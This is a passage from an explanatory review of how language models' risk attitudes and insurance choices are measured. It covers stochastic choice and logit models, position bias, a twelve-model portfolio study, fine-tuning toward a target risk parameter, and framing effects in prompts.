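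Later studies mostly tested the axioms of expected utility directly, and their results conflict. In Andrews's summary, Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models largely satisfy the axioms, while stress tests published in 2026 still found substantial incoherence. *Sparks of Rationality* found widespread violations, though fewer in models that used more reasoning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject matter. A model's score on one set of questions about shares or lotteries may therefore not apply to its choices about insurance.

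Andrews found no published test of whether a model's choices fit expected utility with a single set of subjective probabilities. In related work by Yamin and colleagues, the probabilities models stated did not fully explain their decisions. This is a problem for insurance tests that leave the model to estimate the odds, because two contracts the tester considers matched may not be matched under the probabilities the model acts on.

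## Answers that vary from sample to sample

The consistency tests described so far assume that each answer reveals a fixed preference. But a language model may answer the same question differently in different runs, and these tests would count that as a contradiction. People also reverse a substantial fraction of their choices when they face the same question again minutes or days later, according to the textbook *Stochastic Choice Theory*. A test of risk attitudes therefore needs a definition of preference that allows for random choice.

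### Preference as a probability

Buchanan and Foster count an agent as preferring A to B if it chooses A more than half the time. Under a stricter definition, the agent prefers A only if it never chooses B, and is indifferent if it sometimes chooses each. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, study the stricter definition and point out that it would class someone who picks A 99% of the time as indifferent, although she more plausibly prefers A and occasionally makes a mistake. The stricter definition is unusable for a language model, because the softmax gives every answer some probability, so the model would count as indifferent between all options.

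An even split is ambiguous too, because the agent may be indifferent between the policies or unable to compare them. Suppose an agent chooses evenly between policies X and Y, and still chooses evenly when Y costs £1 more, but always takes the cheaper version of Y over the more expensive one. An indifferent agent couldn't do this, because if X were exactly as good as both versions of Y, the two versions would be as good as each other. Ok and Tserenjigmid interpret this pattern as indecisiveness, meaning that the agent cannot compare X with Y, and a £1 change in price isn't enough to make it prefer either one.

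If a tester accepts only A or B as an answer, one reply is not enough to tell these cases apart. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 language models answer "equal preference" or "depends" as well. When asked for their general principles, the models gave a neutral answer between 48% and 100% of the time. Some of these answers may come from trained caution about moral questions, and a choice between two insurance policies might prompt less of that caution.

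The harm done by forcing an answer depends on how the agent breaks ties. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) examined preference estimates based on forced answers from an indifferent or conflicted chooser. If the chooser in effect tossed a coin, the estimates were not biased in either direction, but systematic ways of breaking ties distorted them. Language models rarely break ties with equal probability, so forcing them to answer can distort the estimates.

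### From the softmax to the logit model

The random utility model separates a stable preference from the noise around it. Each option i has a fixed utility uᵢ, to which the agent adds a random amount before choosing the option with the highest total:

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

Here εᵢ is the noise, drawn separately for each option, and τ sets its size. The noise seldom changes the choice when the fixed utilities are far apart, but often does when they are close. If they are equal, the agent is indifferent and its choice depends only on the noise.

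Daniel McFadden, who turned the idea into a practical method around 1971, recalled in Access Magazine that he had drawn on work in psychology by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. In his account, the probabilities come from differences in taste across people, whereas those for a single language model come from how the software samples tokens.

Buchanan and Foster prove that sampling from a softmax is equivalent to this model if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, which means that εᵢ falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). There is a quick way to see why. The option with the highest uᵢ + τεᵢ is also the one with the lowest value of

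Tᵢ = exp(−εᵢ) × exp(−uᵢ/τ)

The first factor exceeds t with probability exp(−t), like the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random once a minute on average. Multiplying by the second factor makes the alarm go off exp(uᵢ/τ) times a minute instead. When several such alarms are running, the chance that a particular one goes off first is its share of the total rate. That share is the softmax formula given earlier, with the token scores as utilities and the temperature as the size of the noise. Economists call it the logit model. With two options it simplifies to

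ln[P(A)/P(B)] = (u_A − u_B)/τ

so at a temperature of 1, the logarithm of the odds is the gap between the two scores.

The equivalence is exact, but it doesn't show that a model has a utility function, because we can write any set of positive probabilities in this form by setting uᵢ equal to τ ln P(i). A model's answers about which of two cities is larger also fit the formula, but those scores don't represent a preference for large cities. We can test the claim that a model has a utility function only if we require its scores to depend on the options in the same way across questions. Buchanan and Foster accept this, and tested for that consistency before estimating any risk attitude.

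### Twelve models choosing portfolios

The study tested seven models with public weights, from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, and five closed models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. All twelve can answer without reasoning first, and none is among the strongest models of late 2026. Each question offered portfolios with expected returns of 2% to 18% and standard deviations of 10% to 55%, and the model had to reply with one letter.

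For the closed models, whose scores are hidden, Buchanan and Foster usually repeated each question 20 to 50 times. To estimate risk attitudes, they used up to 680 pairs of portfolios for each open model and 400 for each closed one. They presented each pair twice, swapping which portfolio was listed first, as option A.

They also computed six measures of consistency, each with a maximum of 1.

| Measure | Requirement for a perfect score | Scores of the twelve models |
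|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All probability goes to the letters on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios get equal probability | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk gets the higher probability | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Choices among three portfolios never form a cycle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | Preference switches somewhere between a worse portfolio and a better one | 1.000 |
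| Independence | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The perfect scores are easy to get. A model that ignored risk and compared only returns would also score 1 for monotonicity. The continuity measure checks only that the preference switches, so a model that jumped abruptly from one portfolio to the other would pass. The transitivity scores are more informative. Four models produced no cycles, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest score.

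The independence measure tests a distinctive prediction of the logit model. If a model chooses policy A twice as often as policy B, it should still do so after someone adds a third policy that costs more and covers less than either. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Gemma 4 31B's score of 0.122 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15, while Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 means they changed by about 17%. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of portfolios is fairly stable but the strength of its preference is not. This instability could matter on a comparison site with dozens of policies, but a test that offers two contracts at a time avoids the problem.

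However, the measure favours indecisive models, meaning those with small gaps between their scores. Multiplying all of a model's scores by four would make any change in its log odds four times as large without changing its rankings. Buchanan and Foster trained three otherwise identical models to have score gaps in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4, and their independence scores were 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496 respectively. Llama 3.1 8B, which did best of the twelve, also had by far the smallest score gaps.

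### When the order decides

When offered two identical portfolios, nine of the twelve models gave one of the option letters more than 95% of the probability on average. Six of the seven open models leaned towards the first option. This is position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its label or its place in the list. It also affects models' answers about images. On most of the datasets in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (2026), reversing the list of options changed between 3.5% and 36% of the answers.

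*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that models forced to choose express indifference by always picking A, as GPT-4o seemed to do on trade-offs where it had no strong opinion. Averaging the answers over both orders then gives an even split, as it should for an indifferent agent. Buchanan and Foster also treat the bias as harmless in their main text, writing that it appears only when the portfolios are exactly the same, so the model's choice doesn't matter.

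The paper's appendix contradicts this. It reports how often the open models chose the same letter in both orderings of the portfolios, which means they chose a different portfolio each time.

| Portfolios on offer | Choices decided by position |
|---|---|
| One has a higher return and lower risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return but also higher risk | 14% |
| Both have the same estimated utility | 42% |

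The middle row is the kind of choice that reveals a risk attitude, and position decided one in seven of them.

A researcher can also remove the bias by swapping the portfolios. Suppose a model's score for a letter goes up by a when the letter is A, and by d when it stands for portfolio X instead of Y. A's score then exceeds B's by a + d when X is option A, and by a − d when Y is. Half the difference between these two gaps is d, the preference for X. If the gaps are 1.5 and 0.5, for example, a is 1 and d is 0.5. This model favours A in both orders, so at a temperature near zero it would always answer A, and *Utility Engineering*'s method would record indifference even though the scores show a preference for X.

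The bias also varies with the menu. Qwen 3 8B was biased towards the first option in the main set of portfolios and towards the second in a randomly chosen set. It is therefore safer to correct each menu by its own mirror image, as Buchanan and Foster do for the open models, than to subtract an average bias from all of them.

Researchers disagree about whether an option's label or its position is responsible. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews the dispute and cites experiments that moved the letters around and found that the label mattered more. In the portfolio study, the letter A always came first, so swapping the portfolios cancels both effects without separating them. When Buchanan and Foster replaced A and B with randomly chosen labels, the results hardly changed, which suggests that position mattered more in their prompts.

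### How much return for how much risk

To measure risk attitudes, Buchanan and Foster assume that a model values a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ at

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

The term in brackets is the average of the squared return, so this is the expected utility of an agent with u(x) = x − βx². A positive β indicates risk aversion, and an agent with a β of zero considers only the expected return. With returns in percent, a portfolio with an expected return of 8 and a standard deviation of 20 has an expected utility of 8 − 464β, and one with an expected return of 10 and a standard deviation of 30 has 10 − 1,000β. The two are equal when β is 2/536, or about 0.0037, and an agent with a higher β chooses the safer portfolio.

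All twelve estimates of β were positive, from 0.003 to 0.011, and they fall on both sides of the threshold for this menu. The two Qwen models would lean towards the riskier portfolio and seven others towards the safer one. The remaining three estimates round to 0.004, which is too close to the threshold to tell which portfolio those models would favour.

The formula is only an approximation. Its utility function starts to fall once the return exceeds 1/(2β). For Ministral 3 8B, which has the highest β, that point is 44%, so the formula implies that the model would prefer a 50% return to a 60% one, which is implausible. The prompts also gave no distribution of returns, and as we saw with variance, a higher standard deviation doesn't always mean more risk. The estimates show that these models will give up some expected return for a lower standard deviation. This is a weaker condition than either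 kind of risk aversion defined by insurance choices.

A second number, κ, measures how strongly a difference in utility affects the scores. At temperature τ, the log odds of choosing A over B are κ(V_A − V_B)/τ, so a model with a small κ chooses almost at random even when it values the portfolios differently. The estimates of κ ranged from 0.039 to 1.48, and this variation greatly affects how often a model takes the safer option. Suppose both portfolios return 10%, one with a deviation of 20 and the other 30. The estimates imply the following at a temperature of 1, without position bias.

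| Model | β | κ | Chance of choosing the safer portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 1.48 | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.039 | 54% |

Llama's β implies that it would give up more return to avoid risk than the other model would, but Llama chooses the safer portfolio much less often. A tester who reported only the share of safe choices would therefore rank Llama as the less risk-averse of the two.

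With some utility functions, no assumption about noise can prevent such reversals. Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, describe Anne, who is more risk averse than Bob and whose choices are less noisy. Offered a sure $8 or an even chance of $4 or $12, she takes the sure amount 60% of the time and he takes it 57%. When all the amounts triple, the model predicts 62% for her and 65% for him. Sung and Wincelberg prove that the exponential utility function used in the section on deductibles always produces a reversal for some pair of gambles, as does the family of utility functions that includes the square root.

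Sung and Wincelberg's result implies that reversals are avoidable for the quadratic utility in the portfolio study. The reversal between Gemma and Llama comes from their very different values of κ. In *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, Keffert and Schweizer (2024) think that critics of random utility have sometimes demanded too much. They propose a weaker condition on choice probabilities, which some commonly used models already meet.

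Noise can also make two measurements of one preference disagree. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) considers people who have a single indifference value for a gamble, but whose choices and stated values contain different amounts of noise. A model whose certainty equivalent for a coin toss is 8 might take a sure 9 over the toss in 90% of runs, but state a value below 9 in only 60%. This difference would not be evidence that the model has two risk attitudes.

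### Training a model to have a chosen β

Buchanan and Foster also tried to give Llama 3.1 8B a chosen risk attitude by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a narrower task. For each training menu, they calculated the score gap that an agent with the target β would have and adjusted the model's weights to bring its gap closer to that value. They trained one version to be almost risk neutral and another to be moderately risk averse, then estimated β from menus that neither version was trained on.

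| Target β | Estimated β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

Training each version took under three hours and changed the estimate considerably from the original model's 0.0091. The new estimates miss their targets by about 4 and 3.5 of Buchanan and Foster's own standard errors, so the targets lie outside the 95% confidence intervals, although the paper says they lie within them. The misses are still tiny in practice. Offered the earlier choice between returns of 8% and 10%, the first version would take the riskier portfolio 88% of the time, and the second would take the safer one 58% of the time.

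Both versions treated identical portfolios almost equally, with reflexivity scores of 0.994 and 0.987, as expected given that the training directly penalised unequal treatment. The training also penalised changes in the odds between two options when a worse third option was added, yet the more risk-averse version's independence score fell from 0.920 to 0.800.

The estimation method recovered the β that the researchers had set, which is good evidence that the method works. An ordinary model can't provide this check because nobody knows its true β. The result is not evidence that the risk-averse version would buy more insurance, because the training and the test used the same kind of menu and the same formula.

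### When a score gap is a utility

β can be interpreted as a risk attitude only if the formula for V describes the scores, with the same κ in every menu. For the open models, the formula accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in the corrected score gaps on menus that Buchanan and Foster had selected to make the estimates precise, but only 48% to 71% on randomly selected menus. The estimates of β changed by 12% or less between the two sets of menus, so the formula seems to capture the average trade-off well but individual choices less well.

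An open model's scores are always the same for the same prompt, so the part the formula doesn't explain comes from whatever the formula leaves out, not from sampling noise. Similarly, *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits a logit model to choices made at a temperature of zero, where repeated answers hardly vary, and treats the random term as unobserved differences between the dilemmas. A noise estimate from such a study isn't comparable with one from repeated sampling.

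The logit model also assumes that the noise is independent across options and varies around a single ranking. If so, a language model that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time must choose A over C at least 70% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this on seven open models, which compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and the people a runaway car might hit. The models violated this condition by more than independent noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the options were fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman before the athlete.

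The high transitivity scores in the portfolio study don't conflict with this. They depend only on which option in each pair has more than half the probability. A model that chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 55% of the time would pass that test but fail the stronger one. Choices between two pairs of numbers may also be more orderly than choices between people or jokes.

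Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several rankings, each consistent in itself, often predicted the answers better than one noisy ranking, though a single ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B in three of the four tasks. None of the tasks involved risk, but a tester could easily mistake a mixture of risk attitudes for a single moderate one. Suppose a model reasons like the square-root agent in half its runs and follows the expected-value rule in the other half. If it had 20 and an even chance of losing it all, it would always buy full insurance at premiums below 10, half the time between 10 and 15, and never above 15. A logit model with one β would instead predict that purchases decline smoothly as the premium rises. The tester can tell the two patterns apart by repeating the question at several premiums. The difference matters to a user, who gets only one of the runs.

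### One letter and a chain of reasoning

Buchanan and Foster also asked four of the open models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The estimated β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050 for Llama 3.1 8B and rose from 0.0079 to 0.0097 for Gemma 2 9B, so a model's direct answers don't reliably indicate what it will choose after reasoning.

Reasoning didn't remove position bias either. Dividing the bias by κ converts it to units of utility, each worth roughly one percentage point of expected return.

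| Model | Value of being listed first, answering directly | Value after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.0 | −1.9 |

*GYROval* likewise reports that neither asking for reasoning nor telling models that the options are in random order eliminates the bias. These four models are small, and larger ones trained to reason may do better. A score from one run of reasoning also doesn't measure the variation between runs, so repeated runs, such as those Mikaelson and colleagues collected from newer systems, are better evidence.

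### Repeated answers are not separate subjects

The estimates for each closed model use up to 16,000 answers, from 400 menus shown in two orders with 20 repeats of each. In an experiment on people, that many answers might come from hundreds of subjects, but here they all come from one model, so the small standard errors apply only to that model on those menus.

Repeating each menu more times makes the estimate for that menu more precise, but doesn't show how the model would respond to other menus. Suppose a tester wants to know how often, in general, a model chooses insurance over matched contracts. Suppose also that the model's true rate averages 50% but varies between pairs of contracts, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

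| Pairs of contracts | Repeats of each | Total answers | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 5.0 points |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 4.5 points |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 3.6 points |

Doubling the number of pairs reduces the standard error more than asking each question ten times as often. A tester who treated the first 400 answers as coming from 400 independent subjects would report a standard error of 2.5 points, half the correct figure.

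Buchanan and Foster suggest using a first round of questions to find roughly where a language model is indifferent, then mostly repeating questions near that point. In the logit model, one answer to a question where the language model chooses each option half the time is about as informative as five answers to a question where it chooses the same option 95% of the time. Position bias is also strongest when the language model is nearly indifferent, so each of those questions has to appear with its options in both orders.

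## Answers that change with wording

A language model's answers can vary by chance when a prompt is repeated, and they can also shift systematically when the prompt is reworded. Suppose a model buys a policy in 90% of runs when the prompt calls the price a premium, but in 50% when the prompt calls it a fee. With 50 runs of each prompt, the standard error of the difference is about 8 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 40-point gap.

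An agent whose answers vary satisfies description invariance if it chooses each option with the same probability however the prompt describes the options. The insurance theorems assume description invariance because the relation ≿ compares payoffs, not descriptions. If an agent's choice between two contracts depends on their wording, it has no single preference between them, so the theorems don't apply.

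In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) require the same preference only for descriptions that people recognise as equivalent when they see them side by side. A tester can apply this standard to a model by showing it two versions of a prompt and asking whether they offer the same choice. For many changes in wording, the model would say they do not, and a different answer to those versions is no evidence against a stable risk attitude.

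| Change to the prompt | Example | Does a different choice count against a stable attitude? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Premium" becomes "fee" | Yes |
| Giving the same information in another form | A 1% chance of a flood each year becomes a 22% chance of at least one in 25 years | Yes |
| Adding a relevant fact | The policyholder has no savings | No |

The flood figures, a 1% chance each year and a 22% chance of at least one flood in 25 years, come from Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (1985). They describe the same hazard if the years are independent, since 1 − 0.99²⁵ is about 0.22. The paper suggests giving homeowners the 25-year figure to make them take floods more seriously, because using a longer period had worked in laboratory experiments.

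Rewording a gamble can easily remove information that matters to the choice. Marantz and Plonsky, in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, studied gambles that a language model had rewritten without numbers. In one pair, option A paid 1 for sure and option B paid 5 with a probability of 0.23 and 2 otherwise, so B was always better. The rewritten version presented A's consistency as an advantage and B as the choice for risk-takers. Someone who read only that version could reasonably choose A, which would be a mistake given the numbers.

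The word "insurance" may also lead a model to assume things the prompt doesn't state. Real insurers dispute claims and take weeks to pay, so a model that avoids a contract with this label might be allowing for disputes and delays. A prompt can rule this out by stating that the payment is certain and immediate.

### The same loss, called insurance

People react strongly to the insurance label. Kahneman and Tversky describe an experiment by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein in which 80% of participants preferred a 25% chance of losing $200 to a sure loss of $50. When the $50 was described as the price of insurance against the same risk, only 35% refused to pay it. The price is actuarially fair, so the loading can't explain the refusals. Most people looked risk seeking in the first version and risk averse in the second. In *Risk Taking and Problem Context in the Domain of Losses* (1980), Hershey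 and Schoemaker likewise found more risk aversion in an insurance context than in mathematically identical gambles.

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people mind giving up $50 less when they see it as the cost of protection than when they see it as a loss. They found the same effect with a lottery. They asked 132 students whether they would accept a 10% chance of winning $95 with a 90% chance of losing $5, and whether they would pay $5 for a 10% chance of winning $100. The two offers have the same odds and outcomes, but 55 students answered them differently, and 42 of those rejected the first and accepted the second.

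Describing money as a payment made people more willing to buy insurance, which reduces risk, and also more willing to buy a lottery ticket, which increases it. If the explanation is right, the insurance label makes people more willing to pay rather than more cautious, and a tester who recorded only insurance purchases would mistake that willingness for caution.

A description can also make partial protection look complete. Slovic and colleagues told students about a disease that would affect 20% of the population, and a vaccine that would halve the risk. When the vaccine was described as working for half the people who took it, 40% said they would get vaccinated. When it was described as giving complete protection against one of two equally common strains, 57% said they would. Kahneman and Tversky point out that a policy covering fire but not flood could similarly be described as full protection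 against fire or as a reduction in the overall risk of property loss. Under the theorems, a contract's classification depends on what the buyer ends up with, so this policy is partial insurance for a house exposed to both risks, even if the prompt calls it full fire cover.

### Advice in the training data

Much of the text about insurance in a language model's training data is advice. Guides recommend insuring a house, insurers advertise their policies, and consumer groups warn against extended warranties. A model might learn from this text that the usual answer to a question about home insurance is to buy it, and could repeat that answer without weighing any payoffs.

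A language model might learn how people weigh risks from text that records their choices and reasons. Payne proposes this in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), arguing that human judgement about risk is embedded in language and that models acquired this judgement along with its biases. Payne tested five models in a range of scenarios and found that their choices depended on the kind of gain or loss, as well as on whether it was a gain or a loss. This fits Payne's hypothesis, but we would expect the same from a model that had learned different advice for different situations.

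Changing the price can help show whether a model is weighing the risk or only repeating the advice to insure a house. A model that only repeats the advice would buy at both the fair premium and five times that amount, whereas one that weighs the risk would refuse above some price. The tester can also keep every number the same and replace the house with a phone. If the model insures the house but not the phone, something other than the numbers affected its choice.

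*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes a protective decision as an intervention, as an insurance purchase and as a bet. In the insurance version, the model chooses whether to buy protection and also states the probability of the event. The stated probability helps show whether a label changed the model's decision by changing its belief about the odds. If the model states the same probability in each version but makes different decisions, a change in belief is a less likely explanation, though we have seen that models' stated probabilities don't fully account for their decisions.

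### Saving 200 people or letting 400 die

In the best-known demonstration of framing, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone. With this wording, 72% chose the certain option, but only 22% chose it when its outcome was described as 400 deaths. Some people gave conflicting answers to the two versions within a few minutes, and still wanted to keep both answers after rereading the problems.

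Older language models can be at least as sensitive to wording. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) compared gain and loss wording in six of them. Each figure below comes from about 120 runs. In some conditions, the models had access to information cards.

| Model | Safe choices with no cards: gain wording | Loss wording | Safe choices with four cards: gain wording | Loss wording |
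|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 100% | 94% |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 98% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 99% | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% | 100% | 34% |

Testing with only gain wording would have made all six models look risk averse. With loss wording and no cards, four of them usually took the risk. The cards nearly removed the difference between wordings for some models, but not for GPT-4o mini, so a model's sensitivity to wording depends on what else it is shown.

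Wording can also affect a model without changing its choices. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) examined a decision model called Jev, which returns a probability for each option. In one task, Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 runs, whatever the wording. But describing the outcomes as losses lowered the probability it gave the risky option by an average of about 11 percentage points, the opposite of the usual human reaction. If a model were closer to indifferent between the options, a shift of that size could change its choice.

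### Twenty models and three pairs of gambles

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) varied the presentation of gambles more widely. It tested 20 models, including six intermediate training versions of others in the set, and gave the same gambles to 360 people in the United States. Every question used one of three pairs of gambles.

| Option A | Option B | Average of A | Average of B |
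|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Some questions involved gains and others involved losses. The prompt contained either the odds or a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. Models were asked to answer with a letter alone, a letter and a one-sentence explanation, or a letter and a brief mathematical explanation. Counting both orders of the options, there were 324 questions, and each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 1.

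The models fell into two groups. The leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly followed the expected-value rule, with correlations between their choices and the rule's of 0.86 to 1. The correlation was below 0.5 for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues call conversational models. These models were much more sensitive to the order of the options, the explanation requested, and whether the amounts were gains or losses. Neither group closely resembled people, whose choices had a correlation of 0.14 with the rule and at most 0.42 with any of these seven models.

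Ge and colleagues refer to the change from gains to losses as "framing", but it does not test description invariance. Saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as letting 400 die, whereas winning 3,500 is not the same as losing 3,500. An agent gets full marks on their consistency measure if it chooses opposite options in the two versions, as the expected-value rule requires. A very risk-averse agent might choose the sure option both times, accepting a gain of 3,500 in one version and a loss of 3,500 in the other. It would score zero on that pair, even though its attitude to risk had not changed.

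The lists of payoffs come closer to restating the same information. They moved the leading conversational models sharply away from the expected-value rule but had little effect on GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. However, a list may not match the original odds. The paper's example represents a 70% chance of $100 by a list in which 15 of 20 payoffs are $100, or 75%. For the third pair, about 12% of random 20-payoff lists for option A would contain no 7, and a sensible agent given such a list might choose differently. The leading conversational models stayed closer to the rule with 100 payoffs than with 20, so small samples may explain part of the change.

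Asking for an explanation is a cleaner test because it doesn't change the gambles. When asked for a one-sentence explanation, most models made choices closer to the expected-value rule. When asked for a mathematical one, the shift was often smaller. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from the rule in both cases, while the choices of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were stable. Ge and colleagues didn't separate explaining before choosing from explaining afterwards, so it is unclear whether the reasoning changed the answers.

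They also tested eight models with three openings for the prompt, such as "Here are" in place of "You will be provided with". Reasoning models and conversational models remained distinct groups, with an average correlation of 0.91 between reasoning models and 0.31 between a reasoning model and a conversational one. These figures compare different models, so they don't directly show how much any one model's choices changed with the wording.

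Ge and colleagues compared open models with similar origins, and the results suggested that the groups differ because of training in mathematical reasoning. If so, wording may affect the reasoning models less because they calculate each option's average and choose the higher one. This method could not decide between matched contracts, whose averages are equal. None of the study's three pairs of gambles has equal averages, so the study does not show whether wording affects a reasoning model's choice in that case.

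Three pairs are also too few to measure a risk attitude precisely. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory to people's choices between gambles with stated odds. In both versions, a curvature parameter of 1 indicates risk neutrality and values near zero indicate strong risk aversion. From the same choices, one version estimated this parameter at 0.87 and the other at 0.04.

### The same lottery in English and Chinese

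Translation is a more drastic rewording. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and o1-mini to play people who had answered lottery questions in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. Each prompt gave a respondent's age, sex, education, income and city. They also used a Chinese translation for Hong Kong and Nanjing. They estimated relative risk aversion, which is 0 for a risk-neutral agent and ½ for the square-root agent.

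| City | People | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | o1-mini, English | o1-mini, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 1.654 | 0.509 | 0.390 |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.951 | 0.229 | 0.250 |

The largest change is for GPT-4o in Nanjing. One option in that survey was an even chance of 3.85 or 0.1, which averages 1.975. The English estimate implies a certainty equivalent of about 1.51, and the Chinese one about 0.67. Most of the other differences are small. In all four comparisons, the Chinese prompt moved the estimate further from the human one. Song and colleagues suggest this may be due to training mainly on English text.

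Newer models have superseded both GPT-4o and o1-mini, so none of these estimates describes a current system. The paper's summary that both models were more risk averse than people is too broad, since o1-mini was less risk averse than the Hong Kong respondents in either language. The models were also predicting what someone else would choose, and the language of the prompt may have served as a clue about that person. If so, changing the language changed the information in the prompt as well as its wording.

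### Choosing a health plan

Ordinary insurance plans use terms that a shopping agent would encounter. In *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 and GPT-4 choose among four health plan options. The questions covered costs such as deductibles, out-of-pocket limits and specialist visits, and described the customer's family, health and work. The models chose for three fictional people with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1.

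The test had 1,000 questions for each person. For each question, a model answered five times for the right person and five times for the other two. The second set served as negative examples. The language models matched the target choices about as well as an older system that reasons from similar past cases, although the older system did slightly better for Brie.

The stated risk tolerance justifies a different choice, so the experiment measures how well a model follows an assigned attitude, not which plan it would choose by default. The target choices are also debatable. Mainali and colleagues derived them from a neural network fitted to four labelled types of customer. The dataset treats a low premium with a high deductible as a sign of risk tolerance, but as the home insurance figures showed, even a fairly cautious person might refuse to pay the usual price of a low deductible. To measure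 a default attitude, the tester would have to leave out the risk tolerance, state the odds of each medical bill and vary the prices.

### Whether there is a preference to find

Some psychologists concluded from framing effects that people often have no settled preference to measure. Slovic and colleagues argue that we are often unclear about our own values, and that the methods for measuring them influence the answers. In *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1981) doubt that we can speak of the utility function of a person.

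Hershey and colleagues re-examined 28 utility curves from earlier studies. Some researchers had asked people what sure amount would be as good as a gamble, and 16 of their 17 curves showed risk seeking for outcomes below a target. Others had fixed the sure amount and asked what probability of winning would make the gamble equally good, and 9 of their 11 curves showed risk aversion for such outcomes. Under expected utility, both methods should give the same curve. The studies used different people, so the method may not be the only cause, but Hershey and colleagues also report a difference in their own experiments.

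The same argument applies to a language model. If it looks risk averse in one wording and risk seeking in another, each result describes the model together with a prompt, and there is no more reason to treat one as the model's own attitude than the other.

People's choices depend on wording too, and researchers can still predict them. Marantz and Plonsky trained GPT-4o on people's choices between gambles described without numbers, and it correctly predicted the majority choice in 87% of 100 new pairs. Because it needed the wording to do so, its success shows that choices depend on descriptions in a regular way, which would be true even if no attitude to risk influenced them.

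*Domain Effects and Financial Risk Attitudes* (Vlaev, Kusev and colleagues, 2010) provides better evidence for an attitude. People were offered identical gambles in seven financial settings, and three factors explained 68.6% of the variation in their answers. Insurance fell under the same factor as possible losses, while pensions and salaries fell under another. People therefore seem to have attitudes that carry over between some settings, though perhaps not a single attitude that covers them all.

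A model could have a stable response to risk and a separate response to a word. Suppose it buys cover in 90% of runs when the prompt calls it insurance and 60% when the prompt calls it a contract. If the possible losses become more spread out around the same average, these figures rise to 96% and 80%. Both increases add about 1 to the log odds of buying, so in a logit model the response to the extra risk is the same under both wordings, and the word "insurance" adds the same amount to the log odds at both levels of risk. If the extra risk raised one figure and lowered the other, it would be hard to say that the model had any attitude to risk common to both wordings.

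A constant effect can still be large enough to reverse a choice, as the label did for many people facing the $50 premium. With matched contracts, the tester can cancel out a constant effect by giving both options the same label. An agent shopping for a user doesn't have this protection, because sellers write the descriptions. If a model reacts predictably to wording, an insurer can learn which words make it buy. Kahneman and Tversky mention that credit card lobbyists wanted shops to call the difference between cash and card prices a cash discount rather than a card surcharge.

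## Stable answers without a general risk attitude

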